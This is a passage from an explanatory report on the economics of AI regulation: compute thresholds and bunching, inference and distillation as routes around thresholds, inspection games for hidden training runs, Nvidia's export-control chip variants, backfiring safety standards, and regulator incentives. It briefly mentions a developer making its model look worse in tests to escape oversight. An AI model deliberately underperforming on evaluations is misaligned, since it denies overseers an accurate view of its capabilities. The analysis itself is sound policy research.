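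Openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper, because the cost of improving is divided by ω. It also moves the cost of running the model from the generalist to the specialist. Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the specialist's reply:

α₁* = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

If the expression in square brackets is negative, the specialist walks away. The generalist anticipates this reply and compares a few candidates: staying out, opening just to the threshold θ, opening fully, and any point in between where its payoff levels off. Writing A = δ − c and B = ε − δ + c, those points solve

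(3/2)ABω² + [A² + B(1 − δ)]ω + (B − 1)α₀ + A(1 − δ)/2 = 0.

This equation follows from the two payoffs. Qiu and colleagues print a different solution because they mistakenly change a sign when expanding the specialist's reply. They produced their charts with a numerical program, so the mistake doesn't necessarily affect the charts.

The penalty works only if it is large enough. A generalist that would otherwise keep its model closed opens it to the threshold when

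p ≥ θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

Suppose the firms split revenue equally, ε is 0.15, *c* is 0.01, and the specialist adds so little that α₀ and α₁ are both 1. The required penalty is then 1.34θ, which is about 0.27 for a threshold of 0.2 and 0.67 for a threshold of 0.5. At the higher threshold, no penalty makes the generalist comply, because a closed model earns only 0.49 before the penalty. A penalty below 0.49 leaves the model closed, and a larger one drives the generalist out of the market. In the full game, the firms would also renegotiate their shares, which changes these limits.

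What a regulator can achieve depends on the model's starting performance. Without regulation, the generalist tends to release a weak model partly open because it needs the specialist's help, but keeps a strong model closed because the model sells well without that help. For one weak model, with a starting performance of 0.1, Qiu and colleagues find combinations of threshold and penalty that leave both firms better off than no regulation would. At a starting performance of 1, a higher threshold improves the final model and benefits the specialist but leaves the generalist worse off. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty.

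When the generalist complies with the openness rule, it usually opens its model only as far as the threshold requires. This is also bunching, but the developer moves up to the threshold to earn an exemption instead of down to avoid a duty. A heavier burden on regulated developers therefore encourages them to meet an openness threshold but to stay below a compute threshold. The comparison is limited because openness is public and needs no inspection, and because the game-theoretic model counts better performance as a benefit without accounting for safety risks.

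### A fixed threshold loses its meaning

Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A developer that stays under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could, in three years, train a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. Limiting training compute would still put the developer behind its rivals, but it would no longer keep the model below the level of capability that worried the legislature.

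Training runs are also growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that wanted a run of 2 this year would want 9.2 next year. To make it stop at the threshold of 1, the duties would have to cost 8.2²/2, or about 34, up from 0.5 this year. The exact figure depends on the squared cost in the example, but developers at the frontier would soon leave the bunching range even with a different cost function. The smaller firms behind them would then be the ones tempted to stop at the threshold.

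Developers can also spend compute after the main training run, either by fine-tuning the model or by using more compute at inference, each time the model answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Drawing on Pistillo and Villalobos, it lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. California's rule covers part of this because it counts later fine-tuning.

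According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), training a model to reason at length before it answers can take little compute and still improve performance a lot. The paper also points to distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one and keeps much of the large model's ability. The small model's own training compute would then understate what it can do. The paper therefore recommends that any measure of performance based on compute include inference.

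These methods reduce what a developer loses by stopping at the threshold. In the example, suppose extra inference restores three-quarters of that loss. The loss falls to (a − T)²/8, and with K = 0.5, developers who wanted anything from 1 to 3 now stop at the threshold. More developers avoid the duties, and the cut limits their models less. But a developer pays for a bigger training run once and for inference with every answer, so this kind of avoidance suits a firm with a few valuable tasks better than one that serves millions of people.

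*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes inference as a threat to the whole approach of training thresholds. Its main reservation is that many techniques stop improving results after a certain amount of compute, but it cites a counterexample in OpenAI's o3, which was demonstrated with 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model and showed no sign of a plateau. The paper argues that adding inference to the legal total would cause serious problems. For example, a developer knows how much compute a training run used when the run ends, but total inference keeps rising for as long as people use the model, so a harmless and popular chatbot could cross the threshold. One possible fix, the paper suggests, is to keep the limit of 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and add a second, smaller threshold.

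Regulators could replace raw compute with a measure that tracks capability more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses several candidates, including capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better algorithms. This adjustment would keep the threshold meaningful as algorithms improve. But while both sides can count raw FLOP, someone would have to estimate the adjustment, and developers know more about their own algorithms than the regulator does.

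### More models for the same inspectors

As training runs grow, more of them cross a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 165 released models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

They begin with the world's total compute for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate combines a historical trend of 6.3-fold with another analyst's forecast of 3.4-fold, which they weight three times as heavily. They assign 40 per cent of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent afterwards. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took around nine-tenths. The largest run each year takes between 5 and 50 per cent of the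 training total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. When they tested the method on 2020–2023, every actual count fell within their intervals.

The next table adds a regulator with a budget for nine inspections a year (€45 million in the running example). The number of new models each year is the difference between that year's median total and the previous year's, and the regulator inspects each year's new models at most once.

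| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | New that year | Inspection rate | Penalty needed to deter (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 40.9% | 183 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 28.1% | 267 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 22.5% | 333 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 18.8% | 400 |

At the usual penalty of €300 million, the regulator must inspect just over 25 per cent of new models above the threshold to deter hiding. Nine inspections are enough in 2026 but not in 2027, even though the law and the developers' gain from hiding stay the same. By 2028 the regulator needs 13 inspections or a penalty a third higher. In Kumar and Manning's high case, 105 new models cross the threshold in 2028, and nine inspections cover less than 9 per cent of them.

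A higher threshold would also solve the problem for a while. The median forecast is about 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028, and nine inspections would cover 26 per cent of them, which is just enough. But nobody would inspect models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms are steadily making models in that range more capable.

Other counts broadly agree with the forecast. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might have reached it. It also projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Both forecasts count publicly known models, but an inspector also has to consider unannounced runs. Neither accounts for developers shrinking their runs. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that rules could make releasing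 a covered model less attractive, which would make their figures too high.

The Commission can raise the European threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany were pushing for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. In April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Uuk (2026) also notes criticism of the resources for enforcing the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

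A threshold could also rise automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so nine inspections a year would cover more than half of them. But it would give developers a reason to wait. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, a model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall below the threshold after about 18 months, even though it would be no less dangerous in itself.

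*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the frontier by performance instead, as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. To escape that definition, a developer would have to release a worse model or make its model look worse in tests, since using compute more efficiently wouldn't help. But the regulator would have to wait for a trained model to test, whereas a compute threshold can apply while the training run is still being planned.

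### Falling costs bring in new actors

The developers discussed so far are firms that already wanted a large model. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report published in August, considers everyone else who might want a dangerous capability once someone has shown that it exists. Each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring. This widens the gap between the access they want and the access governments will tolerate, and the regime may eventually be unable to sustain the enforcement required.

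For example, suppose a capability costs €800 million today and the cost halves every year. Two actors value it at €800 million or more, four at €400 million or more, and the number doubles each time the value halves. If monitoring each actor willing to pay the current cost takes €5 million a year, monitoring them all takes €10 million a year now, €40 million in two years and €80 million in three. After three years, an authority with €60 million a year could no longer monitor them all, even if policy stayed the same.

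An export control that doubles the cost of the capability postpones the failure by exactly one year. In Sytsma's framework, too, such controls delay a capability's spread but may not contain it permanently. They deter actors for whom the capability is barely worth the cost, just as the duties in the threshold example affect only developers near the threshold.

A regime can last longer if enforcement stays affordable as the number of actors grows. If each doubling of the number of actors raised monitoring costs by only half, the authority in the example would last until the fifth year. Sytsma recommends investing in such enforcement and using the extra time to build defences against misuse. These defences would control the other things an actor needs to cause harm with an AI capability, which may stay scarce after the models no longer are. Sytsma finds that a regime collapses only if three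 conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them.

### Looking for bunching

There is no documented case of a developer cutting a training run to stay under a compute threshold, but the public data could hardly show one. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test results, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP could easily appear as 2 × 10^25 or 0.4 × 10^25, which would hide any cluster of runs below the threshold.

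The estimates may not be reliable, but they don't show the gap that the example predicts. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, nine are estimated at between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six of them at 1.2 × 10^25 or lower. However, the list ends in mid-2025 and the European duties began that August, so the developers had little to avoid when they trained these models.

The American threshold of 10^26 offers a hint in the same direction. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked the reporting order. Since a run of that size normally takes months, xAI had probably done much of the training while the order was still in force. Reporting to the government was a light duty, and the threshold example predicts little bunching when duties are light.

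The list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish under Article 52 could provide better evidence. A shortage of models just above 10^25 would be a sign of bunching. But the list omits models below the threshold that the Commission has not designated, so researchers would need another source to find a cluster of models just below 10^25.

Chips show clear bunching below a regulatory threshold. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data transfer to other chips. Nvidia left the processing performance of its A100 chip above the limit, slowed the transfer speed, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the more powerful H100.

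| Chip for China | First reported | Limit | Original chip | Version for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | 600 GB/s transfer speed | A100: 600 | 400 |
| H800 | March 2023 | 600 GB/s transfer speed | H100: 900 | 400 |
| H20 | November 2023 | 2,400 total processing performance | H100: about 15,800 | 2,368 |

On 17 October 2023, the department dropped the test of transfer speed, and the A800 and H800 fell under the new limits. The limits used "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. For a chip as densely packed as the H20, the restrictions began at 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 to score 2,368, about 1 per cent less. The limits didn't count memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the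 H20 as well.

The redesigned chips could still train the kind of advanced AI models that worried US officials. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had reduced only the specifications that the rule limited. Similarly, a developer subject to a compute threshold can reduce its training compute if it can make up the difference with distillation or inference.

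Nvidia also had a much stronger reason to stay under the limits than most AI developers do. Exceeding them meant losing sales to a whole country, while exceeding a compute threshold mostly means paperwork, tests and audits. Nvidia's chips are therefore good evidence that a company will design to a threshold when enough money depends on it, but weak evidence that today's compute thresholds are strict enough to have that effect.

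## How does competition between developers change the result?

Competition makes hiding a training run more attractive to a developer that expects its rivals to hide theirs. With two rivals, an inspection rate that would deter a lone developer can allow two equilibria, one in which both declare their runs and one in which both hide them. Rivalry also affects how much developers spend on safety, which compute records don't show. Some policies meant to increase that spending can reduce it.

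### Two developers, two equilibria

In the running example, whose figures are all invented, a lone developer gains €60 million by hiding a run. An inspection has an 80 per cent chance of finding the run, and the penalty is €300 million. If the developer has an identical rival, hiding is still worth €60 million when the rival complies, but it is worth €150 million when the rival hides too. A developer that declares its run while its rival hides falls behind and loses €120 million in business. If both hide, neither gets a lead, but each saves €30 million in compliance costs and delay. Hiding therefore leaves the developer €150 million better off than declaring, before any penalty.

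Suppose the regulator commits to inspecting 30 per cent of runs. The expected penalty for hiding is 0.3 × 0.8 × 300 = 72, which gives these payoffs, with developer A's first in each cell:

| | B declares | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| **A declares** | 0, 0 | −120, −12 |
| **A hides** | −12, −120 | −42, −42 |

If B declares, A does best to declare, since hiding would lose it 12. If B hides, A does best to hide, since hiding loses it 42 and declaring loses it 120. It is therefore an equilibrium for both developers to declare, and another for both to hide. Both would prefer the first, but if both are hiding, neither can reach it by changing only its own choice.

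Below an inspection rate of 25 per cent, hiding is the better choice whatever the rival does. Declaring is the better choice whatever the rival does only if the expected penalty exceeds €150 million, which requires an inspection rate above 62.5 per cent. Between those rates, both equilibria exist. The regulator could instead keep the rate at 30 per cent and raise the fine, but the fine would have to exceed €625 million.

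The higher inspection rate is cheap compared with the harm it prevents. Inspecting 62.5 per cent of runs costs €3.1 million per run, against €1.5 million at 30 per cent. If both developers hide at the lower rate, the regulator loses €77.5 million per run. The higher rate is therefore worth paying for if the regulator thinks the chance that the developers will settle on hiding is more than about 2 per cent.

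The regulator would reduce the cost by also promising to inspect one developer whenever it finds the other hiding a run. A developer that hides a run is then more likely to be inspected if its rival hides one too. With a basic inspection rate *q*, each developer's chance of being inspected when both hide runs is q + (1 − q) × 0.8q, which reaches 62.5 per cent when *q* is about 43 per cent. If both comply, the regulator pays only for the basic inspections. The follow-up inspection must take place while the evidence still exists.

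The same structure appears in other areas of regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a two-firm coordination game with two equilibria and proposes mandatory minimum standards to remove the bad one. In the running example, the law already requires both developers to declare, but the bad equilibrium persists because the regulator doesn't inspect often enough.

### What developers believe about each other

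Real developers rarely know what their rivals are doing. Let *x* be one developer's estimate of the chance that its rival is hiding a run. Hiding is then worth 60 + 90x before the penalty, and the developer gains by hiding when this exceeds the expected penalty of 240q.

| Inspection rate | Expected penalty (€ million) | A developer hides if it puts the chance that its rival is hiding above |
|---|---|---|
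| 26% | 62.4 | 3% |
| 30% | 72 | 13% |
| 40% | 96 | 40% |
| 50% | 120 | 67% |
| 62.5% | 150 | never |

At an inspection rate of 30 per cent, a fairly mild suspicion is enough. Each rise of ten percentage points in *x* adds €9 million to the expected gain from hiding, and the regulator would have to raise the fine by €37.5 million to offset that. A rumour that raised *x* from 10 to 60 per cent would weaken deterrence as much as cutting the fine from €300 million to about €112 million.

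Even if neither developer wants to cheat, one may hide because it suspects its rival of hiding, or because it thinks its rival suspects it and will hide for that reason. Inspecting slightly more than 25 per cent of runs was the regulator's best policy when there was only one developer, but with two, even a little mistrust could lead them to hide at that rate.

Public declarations could help. If A publicly declares its training run before B chooses, B's gain from hiding is only 60, so at an inspection rate of 30 per cent B declares as well. A can predict this, so it has good reason to go first. But a declaration proves only that the declared run exists. If B suspects that A is training a second model in secret, only inspections can reassure it.

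Publicly revealing each side's capabilities may also reduce risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites an earlier model of technology races in which it does, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety practically guarantees victory.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond more to their rivals than to their own risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

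The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the round before. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was weaker and depended on the statistical model.

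Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. The game also had no inspector, and players could see what their opponents had done. Developers that hide training runs from each other can't see each other's choices, which gives them more reason to be suspicious.

### Does cheaper compute make AI safer?

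Developers also compete in how they use their compute. Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy compute and divide it between improving a system's performance and making it safe. A "principal", such as a government or a dominant supplier, can change the price. In this model, nobody hides anything and there are no inspections.

Developer *i* spends an amount X_p of compute on performance and X_s on safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

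p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The important parameter is θ. When it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. It can be negative in a market where only safe products perform well, as may be true of self-driving cars.

The developers then enter a contest. With *w* for the chance of winning,

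w_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n).

A developer with twice its only rival's performance therefore wins two times in three. The chance that developer *i* avoids causing a disaster is s_i / (1 + s_i), and multiplying these chances together gives σ, the probability that nobody causes one. If the prize is worth 1, a disaster costs each developer *D* and compute costs *r* per unit, developer *i* expects

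σw_i − (1 − σ)D − r(X_s + X_p).

Suppose the price falls and a developer doubles both kinds of spending. Putting the first formula into the second shows that its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Safety therefore improves if θ is below α/β and gets worse if θ is above it, because performance then grows too fast for the extra safety work to offset. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when everyone can adjust their spending. A higher price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. Their introduction reverses this condition, but their equations and charts agree with the version here.

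Changing the price of compute can have a small effect. With two identical developers, α = β = 0.5, A = 10, B = 1 and D = 1, halving the price from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of avoiding disaster by about two percentage points when θ is 0.5 and lowers it by about one point when θ is 2. In the second case, developers partly offset the drop by putting a larger share of their compute into safety.

Export controls and taxes on chips raise the price of compute, so whether they increase or decrease safety depends on θ, α and β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that results on some safety benchmarks improve with scale, but a benchmark may be a poor measure of the danger of a disaster. They assume that compute is the only input and no developer enters or leaves the race when the price changes.

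### Who should get a discount?

The principal could also charge developers different prices. In the model, a large enough discount for one developer makes the chance of a safe outcome as high as the principal likes. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can win easily and spend heavily on safety. But unless θ is low, safety first falls as that developer's price drops, and it recovers only when the discount becomes very large.

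The result depends on the prize having a fixed value. A developer that wants the most capable system possible may keep spending on performance even when it has no rivals. The model also leaves out the usual objections to creating a monopoly and the possibility that the favoured developer is careless.

When the principal can afford only a modest discount, who should receive it again depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and halve the price for one of them. If every developer could cause a disaster and θ is low, the discount improves safety more when it goes to the less productive developer, because helping the leader would widen the gap and push the other to cut corners. If θ is high enough, the leader is the better choice, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. At the highest values of θ they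 tried, giving no discount was best.

Helping the more cautious developer often fails as a safety policy. Suppose two developers are equally good at safety work, but one wrongly thinks that safety is easy, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Subsidising the cautious developer is better when their beliefs differ very widely, but with a smaller difference it can be safer to subsidise the complacent one. A subsidy for the cautious developer pressures its rival to catch up by neglecting safety, whereas the cautious developer is less willing to cut corners when it is behind.

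All these findings come from a computer program that repeatedly adjusts each developer's spending to the other's until neither wants to change. Jensen and colleagues checked each claim at a finite number of settings and didn't prove any of them mathematically. The claims are reasonable guides to how this model behaves, but they could fail at settings they didn't check.

Governments already subsidise compute for other reasons. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) report in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that Beijing's municipal government has committed 100 million yuan a year to companies working on large AI models. They model a provider that sells fine-tuning to two competing firms, and find that compute subsidies benefit consumers only when compute and data preparation costs are both low. Falling compute costs could therefore make subsidies more attractive to governments. The model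 measures consumers' gains but has no term for disasters, so a subsidy that benefits consumers in the model could still make AI less safe if θ is high.

### How a weak safety standard can backfire

A regulator could set a minimum level of safety directly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low minimum can leave a product less safe than no minimum would. In the paper's model, a generalist firm builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm adapts it for a use such as medicine or law. Each firm would like the other to pay for safety, even though they don't compete for the same customers.

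In the simplest version, the generalist raises safety from 0 to *x* at a cost of x², and the specialist then raises it from *x* to *y* at a cost of (y − x)². Customers value safety, so the finished product earns *y*. If the firms split this revenue equally, their payoffs are

generalist: y/2 − x²; specialist: y/2 − (y − x)².

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, because any further improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist expects this and also contributes 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each firm earns about 0.188.

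Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below its current level of 0.5. If the generalist does no safety work, the specialist has to do all of it, at a cost of 0.49², or about 0.240. The specialist's share of the revenue is 0.245, so it roughly breaks even and stays in business. The generalist then earns 0.245, more than the 0.188 it earned before, so it stops contributing and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

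The table applies the same payoffs to other standards.

| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| none | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| none | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
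| 0.50 | none | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.30 changes nothing, because a generalist that stopped contributing would earn only 0.15. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, most of all just above 0.375, where the product loses about a quarter of its safety. A minimum above 0.5 can't reduce safety in this way, because it requires more than the firms would have provided without it.

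A strong standard for the specialist alone raises safety to 1, but the generalist then takes all the profit. Standards for both firms achieve the same level of safety and leave both better off than they were without regulation. The firms couldn't have achieved this through a private agreement. Once the generalist had contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 if it kept its promise to add 0.5, but 0.313 if it added only 0.25. If the specialist broke its promise, the generalist would be left with 0.125, so it wouldn't make the first investment. An enforceable standard stops the specialist from breaking its promise, much as commitment does for a regulator in an inspection game.

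Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring doesn't depend on these exact numbers. With squared costs like these, some weak standard for the specialist backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. This also happens in a fuller version where the firms invest in both performance and safety, provided they would have invested in both without regulation. In 49,686 simulated games, some standards backfired under each of the three rules the researchers tried for bargaining over revenue shares. Standards slightly above the unregulated level for both firms make both better off under a slightly stricter condition, which excludes cases where safety and performance work greatly reduce each other's costs.

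Backfiring can still occur when enforcement is lax. If the specialist faced an expected penalty of only 0.01 for ignoring the minimum of 0.49, the generalist would contribute 0.14, just enough to make obeying the rule as profitable for the specialist as breaking it. The generalist would still earn more than it did without regulation, about 0.225, and safety would still end at 0.49.

Rules based on a compute threshold mostly apply to firms that train very large AI models, which are the generalists in Laufer and colleagues' game. Laufer and colleagues find no backfiring when the standard applies only to the generalist, which gives some support to regulating upstream developers. However, they assume that the specialist builds on the generalist's safety work. They acknowledge research showing that fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards, in which case the upstream work may be partly wasted.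 They leave competition among several generalists or several specialists to future research. A specialist that could choose between suppliers might refuse a model that had no safety work.

### What compute records leave out

Only one of these models, the two-developer inspection game, concerns monitored training. A developer breaks the rules in that game by hiding a training run, which inspectors could look for by checking chips, power use and providers' records. The other two models concern safety effort, which is much harder to see. Suppose two developers each use 100 units of compute, and one spends 30 of them on safety while the other spends 5. Their chips, electricity bills and reported totals could look the same. Jensen and colleagues note that this problem remains even when the principal knows everything about the developers' abilities, because the same compute can be used for safety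 and for other work. The safety standard in Laufer and colleagues' model assumes that somebody can measure safety, and the model doesn't include compute.

A compute threshold might even discourage safety work. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, including 0.3 × 10^25 for safety training. It could get down to the European threshold by cutting two-thirds of the safety training while keeping all the training that makes the model more capable. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which developers use to make models safer. A legislature could exempt safety training, but developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work, and the regulator would need to tell the two apart.

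In his plain-language summary of the pricing research, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone isn't especially promising. He thinks a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Compute records would help, since a provider knows what each customer spends and can withdraw the discount if the customer fails the audit. The discount also has to be large enough to matter in a race. On the €144 million rental bill used earlier, a 10 per cent discount is worth €14.4 million. That could pay for a good deal of testing, but it wouldn't persuade a developer to accept a delay that would lose it €120 million in business to a rival.

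## What gives regulators and auditors a reason to inspect?

Regulators and auditors keep inspecting only if they lose something when they stop. Rewarding them for each violation they catch doesn't have this effect, because the rewards stop once developers comply. Evolutionary models of AI regulation suggest better incentives, such as customers avoiding a badly regulated product, or an auditor losing a regular payment after missing a violation. Both depend on somebody noticing careless inspection, which is hard when the violation is a hidden training run.

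### A regulator with nothing to gain

In the running example, catching a hidden run is worth €100 million to the regulator because it prevents that much public harm. But the agency's staff don't receive that benefit themselves. If their funding is the same whether or not they inspect, they save money and effort by doing nothing. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with three populations: users, developers and regulators. The model covers AI regulation in general and doesn't include training runs.

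As in the evolutionary models described earlier, players copy others with higher payoffs. A player who meets a member of the same population whose payoff is higher by Δ copies that member with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where β measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. With β at 0.1, an advantage of 4 gives a 60 per cent chance of copying, and no advantage gives 50 per cent. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. The output is the share of time that each combination of strategies prevails in the long run.

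In each game, one user decides whether to adopt an AI system, one developer decides whether to make it safe, and one regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. Alalawi and colleagues use these values in their main simulations:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | user's benefit from safe AI | 4 |
| ε | share of that benefit that remains if the AI is unsafe; negative if it harms the user | varies |
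| b_P | developer's income when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_P | developer's extra cost of safety | 0.5 |
| u | penalty for an unsafe developer | 1.5 |
| b_R | regulator's funding, which it gets only when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_R | regulator's cost of enforcement | 0.5 or 5 |
| v | regulator's cost of punishing a developer | 0.5 |

With the lower enforcement cost, the payoffs are:

| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
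|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adopts | safe | enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| adopts | safe | is lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| adopts | unsafe | enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| adopts | unsafe | is lax | 4ε | 4 | 4 |
| refuses | safe | enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| refuses | safe | is lax | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| refuses | unsafe | enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| refuses | unsafe | is lax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the regulator earns more by being lax. If a share *x* of users adopt and a share *y* of developers are safe, enforcement changes its average payoff by

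−c_R − x(1 − y)v,

which is always negative. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop paying for safety. Users still adopt if unsafe AI is better for them than none (ε above 0) and refuse if it would harm them (ε below 0). A higher penalty changes nothing because nobody imposes it. In the ordinary inspection game, a higher penalty at least saves the regulator money.

### Rewarding regulators for catches

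Suppose the government pays the regulator a reward *R* for each unsafe developer it catches. Enforcement then changes the regulator's payoff by

x(1 − y)(R − v) − c_R.

When everyone adopts, with an enforcement cost of 0.5 and a reward that exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers gain from safety only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Enforcement and safety therefore rise and fall in cycles, as inspection and crime did in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model. Alalawi and colleagues find such cycles in their simulations.

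With the reward, the model is an inspection game again. Over a full cycle, a third of developers are unsafe on average, and the penalty *u* doesn't affect that share. A larger reward reduces it, but never to zero.

The reward must also exceed c_R + v, or enforcement loses money even when every developer is unsafe. This threshold is 1 at the lower enforcement cost and 5.5 at the higher one. The reward fails altogether if unsafe AI harms users, because users then refuse to adopt AI and the regulator has no violations to catch.

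### Users who watch the regulator

Users could instead adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its funding, so enforcement changes its payoff by

x[b_R + (1 − y)(R − v)] − c_R.

If all users behave this way and all developers are safe, the regulator still gains b_R − c_R by enforcing, whereas a reward for catching violations would give it nothing to gain. The model's equations imply that adoption, safety and enforcement can persist together if b_R is greater than c_R and *u* is greater than c_P. The funding of 4 is enough when enforcement costs 0.5, but not when it costs 5.

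Simulations with 100 members in each population gave these results:

| Incentive and enforcement cost | Unsafe AI still benefits users | Unsafe AI harms users |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for catches, low cost | users adopt; safety and enforcement come and go if the reward is large enough | users refuse |
| Reward for catches, high cost | users adopt; developers are mostly unsafe | users refuse |
| Conditional trust, low cost | users adopt, developers are safe, regulators enforce | the same |
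| Conditional trust, high cost | fewer users adopt; behaviour cycles if there is also a large reward | users refuse |

Conditional trust can be harmful when enforcement is too expensive. If even unsafe AI would benefit users, those who insist on good regulation before using AI miss that benefit, and the regulator still doesn't improve.

Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to test AI systems and help users tell good evaluations from bad ones. A register of models would let users see which evaluation applies to which system. Regulators could also publish their planned tests in advance and later report how they handled unexpected findings. Their model, though, assumes that every user already knows whether the regulator enforces the rules.

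### Private auditors in a race

Governments may leave some inspections to private firms. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) asks how a government should pay auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones. The paper's model extends DSAIR, a model of a race between AI companies that The Anh Han and colleagues published in 2020.

Two companies race to develop a new AI capability. The prize is worth *B*, and safe development takes time *W* and costs *c* per unit of time. An unsafe company works *s* times as fast but avoids a disaster only with probability *p*. In a disaster, it loses the prize. With Bova's values of B/W = 100, s = 1.5, p = 0.4 and c = 1, and leaving out the small income that companies earn during the race, a company's payoffs per unit of time are:

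| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | 49 | −1 |
| **Company is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

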